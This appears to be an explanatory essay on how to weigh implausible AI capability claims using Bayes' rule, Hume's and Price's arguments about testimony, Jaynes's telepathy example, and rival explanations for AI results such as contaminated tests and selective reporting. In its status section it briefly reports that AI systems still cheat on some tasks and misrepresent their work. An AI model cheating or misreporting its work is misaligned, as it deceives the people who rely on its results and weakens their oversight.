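# Priors and the Burden of Proof for AI Capability Claims That Seem Implausible

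## What is being claimed about AI, and what does it mean to weigh a claim?

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system reached it in July 2025 (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*).

Claims about what AI can do, or soon will, often meet this kind of disbelief. How much the disbelief should count depends partly on probability theory, which gives a rule for combining an initial sense of unlikeliness with evidence. It also depends partly on the burden of proof, which is the duty to give enough support for a claim; if that duty isn't met, the opposing view stands by default. The Olympiad result does not by itself show that the forecasters reasoned badly, since about one in 43 of the events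 that a good forecaster rates at 2.3% should happen. Judging them would require their whole record and, before that, a clear idea of what sort of claim they were rating.

### Reports, forecasts and claims about dynamics

Some claims are reports that a model has already done something, such as prove a theorem or find a flaw in widely used software. The evidence for a report exists when it is announced, so outsiders can ask to see the proof or rerun the test. The usual doubts are about error and exaggeration.

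A forecast gives a date for an ability that AI does not yet have. The Olympiad question was a good example because it specified a competition, a score and a deadline, which left little to argue about afterwards. Many forecasts are less precise. If someone predicts "human-level AI by 2040", people could still disagree in 2041 about what the prediction meant.

Claims about dynamics describe how AI progress will behave once some condition holds. The most disputed is that AI will improve AI until it far exceeds human ability. Such claims are harder to assess because they may not give a date and no single observation can settle them in advance. Support for them has to come from a causal explanation and any early measurements that bear on it.

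Public arguments usually mix these kinds of claim. Williams uses the name "superintelligence perspective" for a cluster of views common among people who work on AI and its safety. Its holders expect AI systems to take over most of the work of building better AI within a few years, which would dramatically speed up progress. They expect this to quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. They also expect the world to change radically soon after that, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade. Each of these views combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and a combination of claims is usually less likely to be true than any one of them. If each of the three views had a 50% chance given the ones before it, all three together would have a 12.5% chance. An argument against one part of a combination also needn't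 count against the rest, so an argument that the change will come slowly doesn't count against the direction. Williams leans towards scepticism, but thinks even the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The claim that AI will improve AI is much older than the systems people now apply it to. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas, the mathematician John von Neumann came close to this claim in 1949. He suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. Ten years later, the British mathematician I. J. Good said that once people have a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one.

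In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main difficulty in developing artificial intelligence was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby, and with a little more money, the level of the baby Newton. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at that stage, meaning one far faster than any before.

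The version that later writers quote dates from 1965, when Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would do it better than any human and could design even better machines, which would in turn be better designers. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

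The first steps of Good's argument follow almost from the definition. The last step, to an intelligence explosion, needs more support, because a better designer also has the harder job of improving on a better machine. Suppose the first redesign takes two years. If each later redesign takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will fit into four years. If each takes twice as long, the first five take sixty-two years and there is no explosion. Both cases are consistent with everything Good said about ultraintelligent machines, so his "unquestionably" was too strong. Much of the current dispute is about which case is closer to the truth.

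Good also made forecasts that failed. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In 1965 he wrote that it was more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a sentence that Vinge (1993) quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. These failures are evidence against Good's sense of timing, but they are little evidence about his claim on dynamics, which concerns what happens after such a machine exists, and nobody has yet built one. Good himself separated the two to some degree. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that retrieve information, translate, and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. This roughly describes the chatbots of the early 2020s. But he thought it "odds on" that the ceiling did not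 exist.

Authors since Good have meant different things by an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Progress could speed up this much for a while and then slow down. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against a more demanding claim, that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. A reader could reasonably find the acceleration likely and the singularity hypothesis far-fetched, so it helps to check which claim is meant each time.

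### Superintelligence and transformative AI

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms even the most gifted people in nearly every field, from science to social skills and general wisdom. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but perform much worse than a human brain in many fields (one cannot have a conversation with the scientific community). It also excludes a program that outperforms every mathematician but only at mathematics. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, so even a spectacular result in one field may leave superintelligence some way off.

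Transformative AI is defined by its effects. In 2016 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The organisation found that most readers took this to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" that business writers describe. To correct them, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the original industrial revolution is far larger than the changes caused by the Black Death or either world war. Holden Karnofsky, then the organisation's co-chief executive, later used a looser wording: AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he mainly had in mind systems that automate all the human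 activities needed to speed up science and technology.

Superintelligence and a transformed world could each come without the other. A very large number of AI researchers, each about as good as a human researcher, might transform the world even if no single system were superintelligent. Conversely, Chan and colleagues point out that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, factories need supply chains, and regulators need to be satisfied.

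Even once "transformative AI" is defined, a forecast of it needs a date, because the probability depends on the year. Karnofsky put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Weighing a claim means asking how probable it is and how evidence should change that probability. The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before considering a particular piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after considering it. The likelihood ratio links the two. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

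The arithmetic is easiest with odds. The odds of a claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines them, are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule then needs a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

If a claim has prior odds of 1 to 99, evidence that is ten times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false raises the odds to 10 to 99. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts these odds to a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.

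Counting cases shows why. Imagine 10,000 claims of this sort, of which 100 are true and 9,900 are false. Suppose the evidence appears for half of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, so it is ten times as likely to appear for a true claim. It will then appear for 50 true claims and 495 false ones. Of the 545 claims with this evidence, 50 are true, which is again about 9%. The evidence is good enough to make a claim about nine times more probable than before, but the claim is still probably false. When people disagree about a surprising AI result, sometimes one side is focusing on how much the evidence raised the probability and the other on how low it remains.

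Evidence of a given strength can leave a claim likely or unlikely, depending on how likely it was beforehand. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022), a set of course slides, gives a medical example. About one person in 15,000 has Marfan's syndrome, a disease of connective tissue. Certain eye problems appear in 70% of people who have it and 7% of people who do not, the same ratio of ten. A patient with the eye problems still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the disease.

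Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds in the same way, with the old posterior as the new prior. For the claim that began at 1%, a second piece of evidence with a ratio of ten would raise the probability to just over 50%, and a third would raise it to 91%. This holds only if the pieces are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one piece doesn't change how likely we think the others are. If three newspapers repeat one company's announcement, their reports count as one piece of evidence.

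Because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the strength of the evidence, a prior of zero stays at zero, and no evidence can change the mind of someone who considers a claim impossible. According to Gizmodo, the Bayesian statistician I. J. Good, who also predicted thinking machines, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that new data could still change his mind.

The rule also helps show whether a disagreement comes from the priors or the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people with different priors can often agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data. If one reader starts at 1%, another starts at 20%, and both accept a likelihood ratio of ten, they finish at about 9% and 71%. The first thinks the claim is probably false and the second thinks it is probably true, even though they agree about the evidence. This works best for reports,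 where one can estimate how often announcements of a given kind turn out to be false. Claims about dynamics have no such frequency, and people tend to disagree about the likelihood ratio as well as the prior.

### Probability, burden and action

Bayes' rule gives only the probability that a claim is true. In disputes about AI, people confuse how probable a claim is with who has to argue for it and what people should do while the claim is unresolved.

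The phrase "burden of proof" makes it easy to confuse a claim's prior probability with its advocates' duty to provide evidence. Karnofsky uses the phrase for a starting probability, which further evidence might then overcome. Thorstad equates an extraordinary claim with one that has a low prior, and argues that advocates of the singularity hypothesis therefore owe strong evidence for it. The two ideas are related, since a claim with a low prior needs strong evidence before anyone should believe it. But the burden of proof doesn't depend only on the prior, since a prosecutor bears it even when everyone in the courtroom thinks the defendant probably did it.

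What to do in the meantime also depends on the stakes. Good had argued by 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". Chan and colleagues reason the same way about an intelligence explosion, which they regard as uncertain but deserving of urgent preparation. Someone can consistently give a claim a 9% probability, expect its proponents to make the case, and still pay for precautions, much as homeowners insure against fires they do not expect to have. Belief, burden of proof and action are separate questions, so a lack of proof does not by itself justify ignoring a claim, and enormous stakes are not a reason to believe it, because Bayes' rule does not include the size of the stakes.

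### Where AI stands in December 2026

Some claims about AI that once sounded far-fetched are now reported as established fact. AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, their share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. The best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. They also still cheat on some tasks, misrepresent their work and fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Williams adds that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024, and that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The intelligence explosion remains a claim about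 the future. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains from automated AI research had not yet reached the level needed to start one, though the newest systems were probably getting close.

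## Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?

People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen often appeal to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad relies on it in arguing against the singularity hypothesis, and sceptics also apply it to reports that a model has proved a theorem. The maxim isn't much use until someone explains what makes a claim extraordinary and how much evidence would be enough. The natural explanation, that a claim is extraordinary if it reports a very rare event, is badly incomplete, as the minister Richard Price showed in the 1760s with an example about a lottery.

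### From Hume to Sagan

Price was replying to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume wanted an argument against every report of a religious miracle. He began from the principle that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He thought we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports are usually true. But if a witness reports something we have never seen, experience also gives us a reason to doubt it, and we have to weigh that reason against our trust in the witness. Hume's rule was that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that this had happened or that the person was lying or mistaken, and would reject whichever was "the greater miracle".

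*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, argues, much like the modern maxim, that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proofs it needs. Witnesses can deceive or make mistakes, and these explanations become more likely as the event becomes less likely. A later chapter, *Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies*, gives a numerical example in which an urn holds 999 black balls and one white one. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that it was white. In 10,000 such draws, the ball would be white ten times, and the witness would correctly report nine of them. It would be black 9,990 times, and the witness would falsely call it white 999 times. So only 9 of the 1,008 reports of a white ball, less than 1%, would be true.

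The familiar wording developed in English over the next century and a half. Loxton (2012), in *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence*, found a version from 1824 that a Christian writer used against the Quakers. Another, from 1895, was used to argue that Christ made extraordinary claims and then proved them with miracles, a position far from Hume's. In 1975 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and contrasted a witness who saw two men shaking hands with one who saw two men floating in the air. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, credits the astronomer Carl Sagan with the maxim's current popularity. Sagan used it in *Broca's Brain* (1979), mostly in discussing levitation, alien spacecraft and other paranormal claims.

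### The maxim in numbers

Bayes' rule makes the maxim precise if "extraordinary evidence" means evidence with a very large likelihood ratio. A claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999, so it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds. Most people would want to be surer than that before calling something a fact. Reaching a probability of 95% takes a ratio of about 19,000, and 99% takes almost 99,000.

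A ratio that large requires evidence that would be very unlikely to turn up if the claim were false. Suppose a company's demonstration would succeed half the time if its model had a certain ability, and one time in ten if it didn't. The ratio is five. Even if the demonstration were certain to succeed when the model had the ability, the ratio would be only ten. Reaching 999 requires a test that a model without the ability would pass no more than about once in a thousand tries.

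### Price's lottery

Price prepared Thomas Bayes's work on probability for publication after Bayes died, then used it against Hume. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes the last of Price's *Four Dissertations* (1767) as a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume's argument. Price pointed out that we routinely believe reports of very improbable events. The odds against any particular lottery ticket winning are huge, but when a newspaper prints the winning number, readers rightly believe it.

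Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and a newspaper names the winner correctly 99% of the time. It reports that ticket 475,813 won. Before the report, the odds on that ticket were 1 to 999,999. If the ticket won, the newspaper had a 99% chance of printing its number. If it lost, the newspaper must have made an error, which happens 1% of the time, and picked this ticket from the 999,999 wrong ones. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong tickets, the chance of both is about one in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million and the posterior odds are about 99 to 1, so the report is about 99% likely to be true.

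With a billion tickets, the claim would still be 99% credible. The rarity of the win does not affect its credibility, because the large number of tickets that makes the win improbable also makes that particular mistake improbable.

Now suppose that every false report would name ticket 475,813, perhaps because the editor owns it. If the ticket did not win, the newspaper has a 1% chance of saying that it did. The likelihood ratio falls to 99 and the posterior odds are 99 to 999,999, so the report has about a 0.01% chance of being true. The newspaper's error rate and the ticket's prior chance of winning are the same as before, so the report is less credible only because every false report now names this ticket.

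A much weaker bias would do most of the damage:

| How often a false report would name this ticket | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the ticket won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 999,999 (errors fall evenly) | 99 million | 99% |
| 1 time in 100,000 | 9.9 million | 91% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 990,000 | 50% |
| 1 time in 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Every time | 99 | 0.01% |

If the editor's interest influenced just one in 10,000 false reports, the report would be as likely to be false as true. So the motive for a false report matters more than the rarity of the event. Rarity counts heavily against a report, but only when false reports favour the claim in question.

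Laplace's calculations show the same pattern. When his witness announces that number 79 has been drawn from an urn of a thousand numbers, the announcement has a 90% chance of being true. If the witness has bet on 79, and would name it in one lie out of nine, the chance falls to 7.5%. A report of the white ball is even less credible, even if the witness has no motive to lie, because a witness who misreports a black ball can only call it white. Strictly, then, a report's credibility depends on how often a false report would take that particular form, and a motive is one common reason why it would.

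In the lottery case, Hume's rule should compare the ticket's 1 in a million chance of winning with the chance of this particular false report, which is about 1 in 100 million if the newspaper's errors fall evenly across tickets. The false report is less likely than the win, so the rule correctly favors believing the newspaper. Using the newspaper's overall error rate of 1 in 100 instead would mean rejecting every printed lottery result. The philosopher of science John Earman is much more critical of Hume. He argues in *Hume's Abject Failure* that an adequate theory of evidence has to allow that testimony could make even a resurrection credible, while giving little credit to most of the actual reports.

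Hume is more convincing in the second half of his essay, where he discusses motives. He observes that people enjoy wonder and like to be the first to tell news. In country towns, he says, two young people of equal rank can't meet twice without the whole neighbourhood gossiping that they will marry. Although marriages are common, this gossip is unreliable because people enjoy spreading it.

An announcement that an AI has proved a famous conjecture has something in common with the editor's ticket. A company that wants attention has little reason to invent a proof of an obscure lemma, so false announcements will tend to be about famous problems. That is a reason to discount the announcement, but a much weaker one when outsiders can check the proof, since the company's wish for attention doesn't make a wrong proof pass. The likelihood ratio also has to account for other ways to get an impressive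 result without the claimed ability, such as training a model on the test answers.

### Why strong evidence is common

Likelihood ratios in the millions are common in everyday life, not only in lotteries. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu uses his own name as an example. Perhaps one person in a million is called Mark Xu, but once he has introduced himself, a stranger would probably accept a bet at 20:1 that his driving licence shows that name. His one-sentence introduction has moved the odds from 1:1,000,000 to 20:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 20 million. Xu suspects that people who work through Bayes' rule explicitly end up with probabilities too close to the middle, because they accept the tiny prior but cannot believe that ordinary evidence is strong enough to overcome it.

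The introduction is good evidence for the same reason as the lottery report. A man lying about his name would have a vast number of names to choose from and no special reason to pick this one. A commenter on Xu's essay pointed out that the evidence would be weaker if the man had said he was Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister, because a joker is far more likely to pick a famous name. The commenter borrowed the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between claims that are merely unlikely and claims that are "fishy", meaning that we could easily have heard them even if they were false.

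Another reader, Marcello Herreshoff, pointed out that strong evidence is much better at making an improbable claim likely than at making a likely claim certain. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, no amount of studying licences can make anyone more than 99.9% sure of who they are talking to. This is a fair limit on Xu's argument, but the main point still holds. Even for a claim with a low prior, one good test may be enough, without years of evidence, if a false claim would almost never pass it.

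### A strange claim as evidence

In 2007, the economist Robin Hanson argued that making a strange claim is itself evidence for it, and often strong evidence, because people seldom say astonishing things without a reason. If a sober colleague said that a plane had just crashed into the car park, most of us would believe it, though planes almost never crash into car parks. Hanson considered the maxim appropriate only for subjects where people too easily claim more than their evidence justifies.

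Hanson's *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* (2007) examines how much to discount such claims. In the model, someone receives an imperfect signal about the size of the next disaster and announces an estimate. The announcer benefits from accuracy but also from attention, and a bigger disaster brings more attention. A rational listener should correct for the exaggeration this encourages and for random error in the announcer's judgement. Because small disasters are much more common than large ones, a very high estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

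In the model, neither correction depends on how improbable the announced disaster is. The listener divides a forecast of a million deaths by the same factor as a forecast of a thousand. This result relies on Hanson's assumption that the chance of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. If very large disasters were much rarer than he assumed, the listener would need to discount the biggest forecasts more. But the model shows that a more extreme claim doesn't always deserve a bigger discount.

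The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Hanson was giving too little weight to the prior. In *Some claims are just too extraordinary* (2007), he wrote that he would not believe someone who said their coffee was disobeying the conservation of angular momentum. He might believe the same report in a physics journal after at least three replications, because replication is designed to keep false claims out. Even that could be insufficient, he noted, since some journals claim to publish replicated reports of extrasensory perception. The two positions are compatible because Hanson was mainly talking about the likelihood ratio and Yudkowsky about the prior, and Bayes' rule multiplies them. Hardly anyone lies about the angular momentum of coffee, so the claim is decent evidence, but the prior is so low that this evidence makes no practical difference.

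Hanson's later paper, *When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?*, argues that the answer depends on who makes the claim. An extraordinary claim is extraordinary evidence if the speaker's reports contain little random error, but if they contain a lot, it is more likely to be "unusual noise than unusual truth". The noise also grows exponentially as a report passes from person to person, so a researcher's own account of an AI result is better evidence than a journalist's headline based on a press release, even if nobody along the way meant to mislead.

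Hanson has applied similar reasoning to flying saucers. *Epistemics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him on the more than 100,000 UFO sightings reported since 1940, about 5% of which he considers hard to explain. He concluded that he had to put substantial weight on at least some of them being real and amazing devices, from secret groups on Earth or elsewhere. But picking the most puzzling 5% of 100,000 reports also picks out the most unusual errors, so a few thousand puzzling cases could be left over even if every sighting had an ordinary cause.

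### When evidence adds up

People often defend a surprising claim with several moderate pieces of evidence, which can work very well when the pieces are independent. If a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, the ratios multiply to 1,000 and the probability rises to about 50%. If the second and third pieces only repeat the first, the combined ratio is still 10 and the probability rises only to about 1%. When the pieces partly overlap, the ratio for each new piece has to take account of those already counted. If the second and third have ratios of only 2 after this adjustment, the combined ratio is 40 and the probability rises to about 4%.

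Central to Price's reply to Hume was the argument that Hume had underestimated the combined weight of several independent witnesses. In Laplace's urn example, one ball in a million is white, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that the white ball was drawn. Each such report multiplies the odds by 9, so after one report the probability that the ball was white is about 1 in 111,000. If six such witnesses agree and their errors are independent, the probability rises to about 35%, and a seventh raises it to 83%.

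Laplace was careful to specify that the witnesses must be independent. In another of his examples, two witnesses say that number 2 was drawn from an urn of a hundred numbers. One is right nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten. If they have no "secret agreement", there are 2,079 chances in 2,080 that the number really was 2. If the second witness just copies the first, the probability is 90%, the same as for the first witness alone.

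Pieces of evidence can share a source of error without anyone agreeing to it. One reader of Xu's essay suggested that a year of excellent returns is strong evidence of being among the top 1% of stock traders. The data scientist Satvik Beri replied that markets tend to behave in the same way for long periods, so a strategy that suits one of these periods may do well all year and then do no better than average. The year's roughly 250 trading days are therefore much closer to one piece of evidence than to 250.

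A model's scores on several mathematics tests can have the same weakness. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in how a company runs its tests would produce high scores on all of them, whether or not the model has the ability. Then the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100, no matter how many more tests the company runs the same way. A claim that started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 could rise to at most about 9%. A single test by an outsider who uses a different method could provide stronger evidence than the company's next fifty tests.

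### Unlikely or merely strange

Deming complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Truzzi defined it as unexpected, but what is unexpected depends on the person. Deming thinks this vagueness lets people use the maxim against anything outside majority opinion. In 2007 some geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America about 12,900 years ago and suddenly cooled the climate. They pointed to glass and carbon spherules, iridium, and signs of widespread fires in the sediment. Two critics called this an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Large objects do sometimes hit the Earth, so a reader can learn very little from that label about how likely this impact was.

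Deming proposes calling a claim extraordinary only when a mass of evidence supports its exact opposite. A report that a dropped stone stayed in the air would qualify. A claim in 1900 that people could build a heavier-than-air flying machine would not, because evidence that stones fall is not evidence about machines with engines and wings. He is right about the flying machine. The failures of one kind of thing are weak evidence about a different kind, which people often forget when they cite the failures of older AI systems against newer ones.

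But "exact" is too strict. Deming says that if even one parameter of a cold fusion experiment differs from earlier trials, a single success makes the evidence one to zero in its favour. By that standard, a new design for a perpetual motion machine would be no more extraordinary than a new design for a kettle, since nobody has tested that exact machine. The perpetual motion machine has a low prior because conservation of energy has held in a huge variety of machines, which is good evidence that it also holds in untested ones.

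Deming attributes his definition to Hume, but it fits what Hume called miraculous better than what he called extraordinary. Hume tells of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince had never been anywhere cold, so frost was very unlike anything in his experience but didn't contradict it. In a note that Loxton reproduces, Hume calls freezing extraordinary but not miraculous, and says that people in a warm climate need "a pretty strong testimony" before they believe in it. He thought the prince "reasoned justly", even though the prince was wrong. Someone whose experience of AI ends with the chatbots of 2023 is in a similar position, and can reasonably doubt a report about the systems of 2026 until they have looked at the evidence.

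A claim can also be extremely improbable without being strange. Laplace noted that nobody is amazed when number 475,813 comes out of an urn of a million numbers, although the chance was one in a million. But if we find letters on a table that spell "Constantinople", we conclude that someone arranged them, even though chance was as likely to produce that sequence as any other sequence of the same letters. The sequence strikes us as strange because there is an obvious alternative to chance, and we should assess that alternative.

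Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Extraordinary claims* gives two main reasons for a claim to have a low prior. The claim may contain precise details that nothing yet supports, or it may violate a deep generalisation about how the world works. A claim is not extraordinary in this sense just because it has dramatic consequences or few believers. If the disbelievers are in a good position to know, their disbelief is evidence, but it belongs with the rest of the evidence and not in the definition of an extraordinary claim.

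Weinberg, in *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?*, similarly denies that a claim's novelty, usefulness or complexity necessarily changes how much evidence it needs. His view of complexity seems to conflict with Arbital, but a claim about something complicated, such as a new chip, may be quite ordinary. A claim that is itself made up of many uncertain parts, all of which have to be true, becomes less probable with each part added.

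### Does the maxim add anything to Bayes' rule?

The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows directly from Bayes' rule if an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. As a statement about probability, the maxim adds nothing to the rule. The rule is also more useful, because it gives the amount of evidence needed and applies to ordinary claims as well. Deming is right that science does not have two kinds of evidence, one for ordinary claims and one for extraordinary ones.

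The maxim can lead people to discard evidence that isn't sufficient by itself. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of one in a million, and new evidence supports it with a likelihood ratio of 50. The claim is still very probably false, at about 1 in 20,000, and someone who applies the maxim might say there is "no evidence" for it. But the next update should start from 1 in 20,000, and someone who has gone back to one in a million will be too sceptical by a factor of 50. After three such independent pieces of evidence, the probability should be about 11%, but someone who dismissed each in turn would still put it at one in a million.

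The maxim does help as practical advice about checking. Suppose a test always detects a real ability and gives a false positive in 1% of cases where the ability is absent. A positive result has about a 1% chance of being wrong if the prior was 50%, but about a 91% chance if the prior was 1 in 1,000. A laboratory that has used this test without trouble could therefore be badly misled when it first applies the test to a very improbable claim. Errors that were once too rare to bother with become the most likely explanation for a positive result, so the laboratory needs to look for them.

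Sagan also meant the maxim as a view about who should do the work of proving a claim, which Bayes' rule doesn't cover. He wrote that the burden of proof should fall on the people who make the proposals. Two readers can accept the maxim and agree about the burden of proof but still give the same claim about AI very different priors, and repeating the maxim will not resolve their disagreement.

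## When a surprising AI result is announced, what else could explain it?

An announced AI result can be wrong for reasons other than chance. The physicist E. T. Jaynes used a telepathy experiment to show how badly a calculation can go wrong when it omits one of these reasons.

### Mrs Stewart's cards

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003), Jaynes discussed a 1954 report on Gloria Stewart, who guessed cards. By chance alone, she should have been right one time in five. Over 37,100 trials, that means about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. The experimenters reported 9,410. Her success rate was only 25.4%, but that is almost 26 standard deviations above what chance predicts.

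The likelihood ratio in favour of a telepath who is right 25.4% of the time, compared with luck, is about 10 to the power of 136. Jaynes put his own prior odds on telepathy at about one to ten billion. If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the posterior probability of telepathy would still have more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

Jaynes still didn't believe in telepathy, because the calculation left out other ways to get the same report. Someone could have made mistakes in the records. Mrs Stewart could have used a small mirror, the researchers could have left out her bad days, or somebody could have invented the whole experiment. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Deception could produce 9,410 correct guesses about as easily as real telepathy could, so the score leaves their relative odds about the same. If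 the prior probability of deception was 1 in 1,000, telepathy ends up at about 1 in 10 million and deception at almost 100%.

More trials run the same way would have made only luck a less likely explanation. Jaynes concluded that believers in telepathy would persuade scientists only if they pushed the combined probability of all forms of deception below the probability of telepathy. He noted that later investigations supported the deception hypothesis in this case.

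The same reasoning can lead careful people to reject something true. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stones falling from the sky as folklore, and they changed their minds only after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and a colleague found a way to analyse magnetic resonance signals that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought other researchers would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but a gain this large made them suspect that the two were charlatans. So Jaynes and his colleague gave away their computer programs, and the method won acceptance after doubters tried it on data of their own choosing.

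### Why the same announcement can drive people apart

The blog post *Converging and diverging views* (2009) reproduces a passage in which Jaynes showed that two reasonable people often don't move closer together as they see more of the same evidence. The evidence is usually somebody's claim that a thing happened, and people may disagree about how far to trust the claimant. He thought scientists tend to agree quickly because they trust each other's experiments, while in politics almost everyone suspects the source.

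Two readers might both give a 20% probability to the claim that a company's model has proved a certain theorem. The company then announces the proof without publishing it. One reader thinks companies often keep their methods secret, and puts the chance of such an announcement at 40% if the proof exists and 10% if it doesn't. That likelihood ratio of four raises the probability to 50%. The other reader thinks a company with a real proof would almost certainly show it, and puts the same chances at 10% and 30%. That ratio of one third lowers the probability to about 8%. Both readers apply Bayes' rule correctly but disagree about how companies behave, which is a factual question they could investigate.

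Jaynes overstated the point when he wrote that if deception is more probable beforehand than the claim, hearing the claim has the opposite effect to the one its author wants. In his own example, the probability of telepathy rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million. It stays tiny because the probability of deception rises too. A commenter on the blog post objected that even a deceitful opponent's assertion shouldn't make a claim less probable, since the opponent is at least slightly more likely to assert it if it's true. That is usually right, except in cases like the suspicious reader's, where the form of the announcement is itself evidence against the claim.

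### Rival explanations for an AI result

Most other explanations for a surprising AI result don't involve deception. One is that the model has already seen the test answers. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, and if that text includes a test's questions and solutions, a high score may show only that the model remembers them. Researchers can avoid this by using problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026.

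Their test also deals with selective reporting, because every model gets the same problems and the same budget of $300 for each, and failures count. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Readers can't work out such a rate from announcements that report only successes. Google DeepMind did give the total in May 2026, when it reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Without that total, readers wouldn't know that the agent had failed on 344. Selective reporting misleads people about what a model can usually do, even when every reported proof is correct.

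The grading can also be wrong. In *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, a discussion among users of a proof-checking language, Fabricius (2021) reported that an expert committee in India had approved a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after a long open review. Another mathematician replied that people had known about the error for years. AI has made bad grading easier to get. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who chose the 68 problems, told Quanta Magazine that he was seeing many more papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI had both written and checked the proof, and which no human had read.

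A correct answer may also have been published already. Finding a forgotten solution in a 1970s journal is useful, but it is poor evidence that a model can discover new mathematics.

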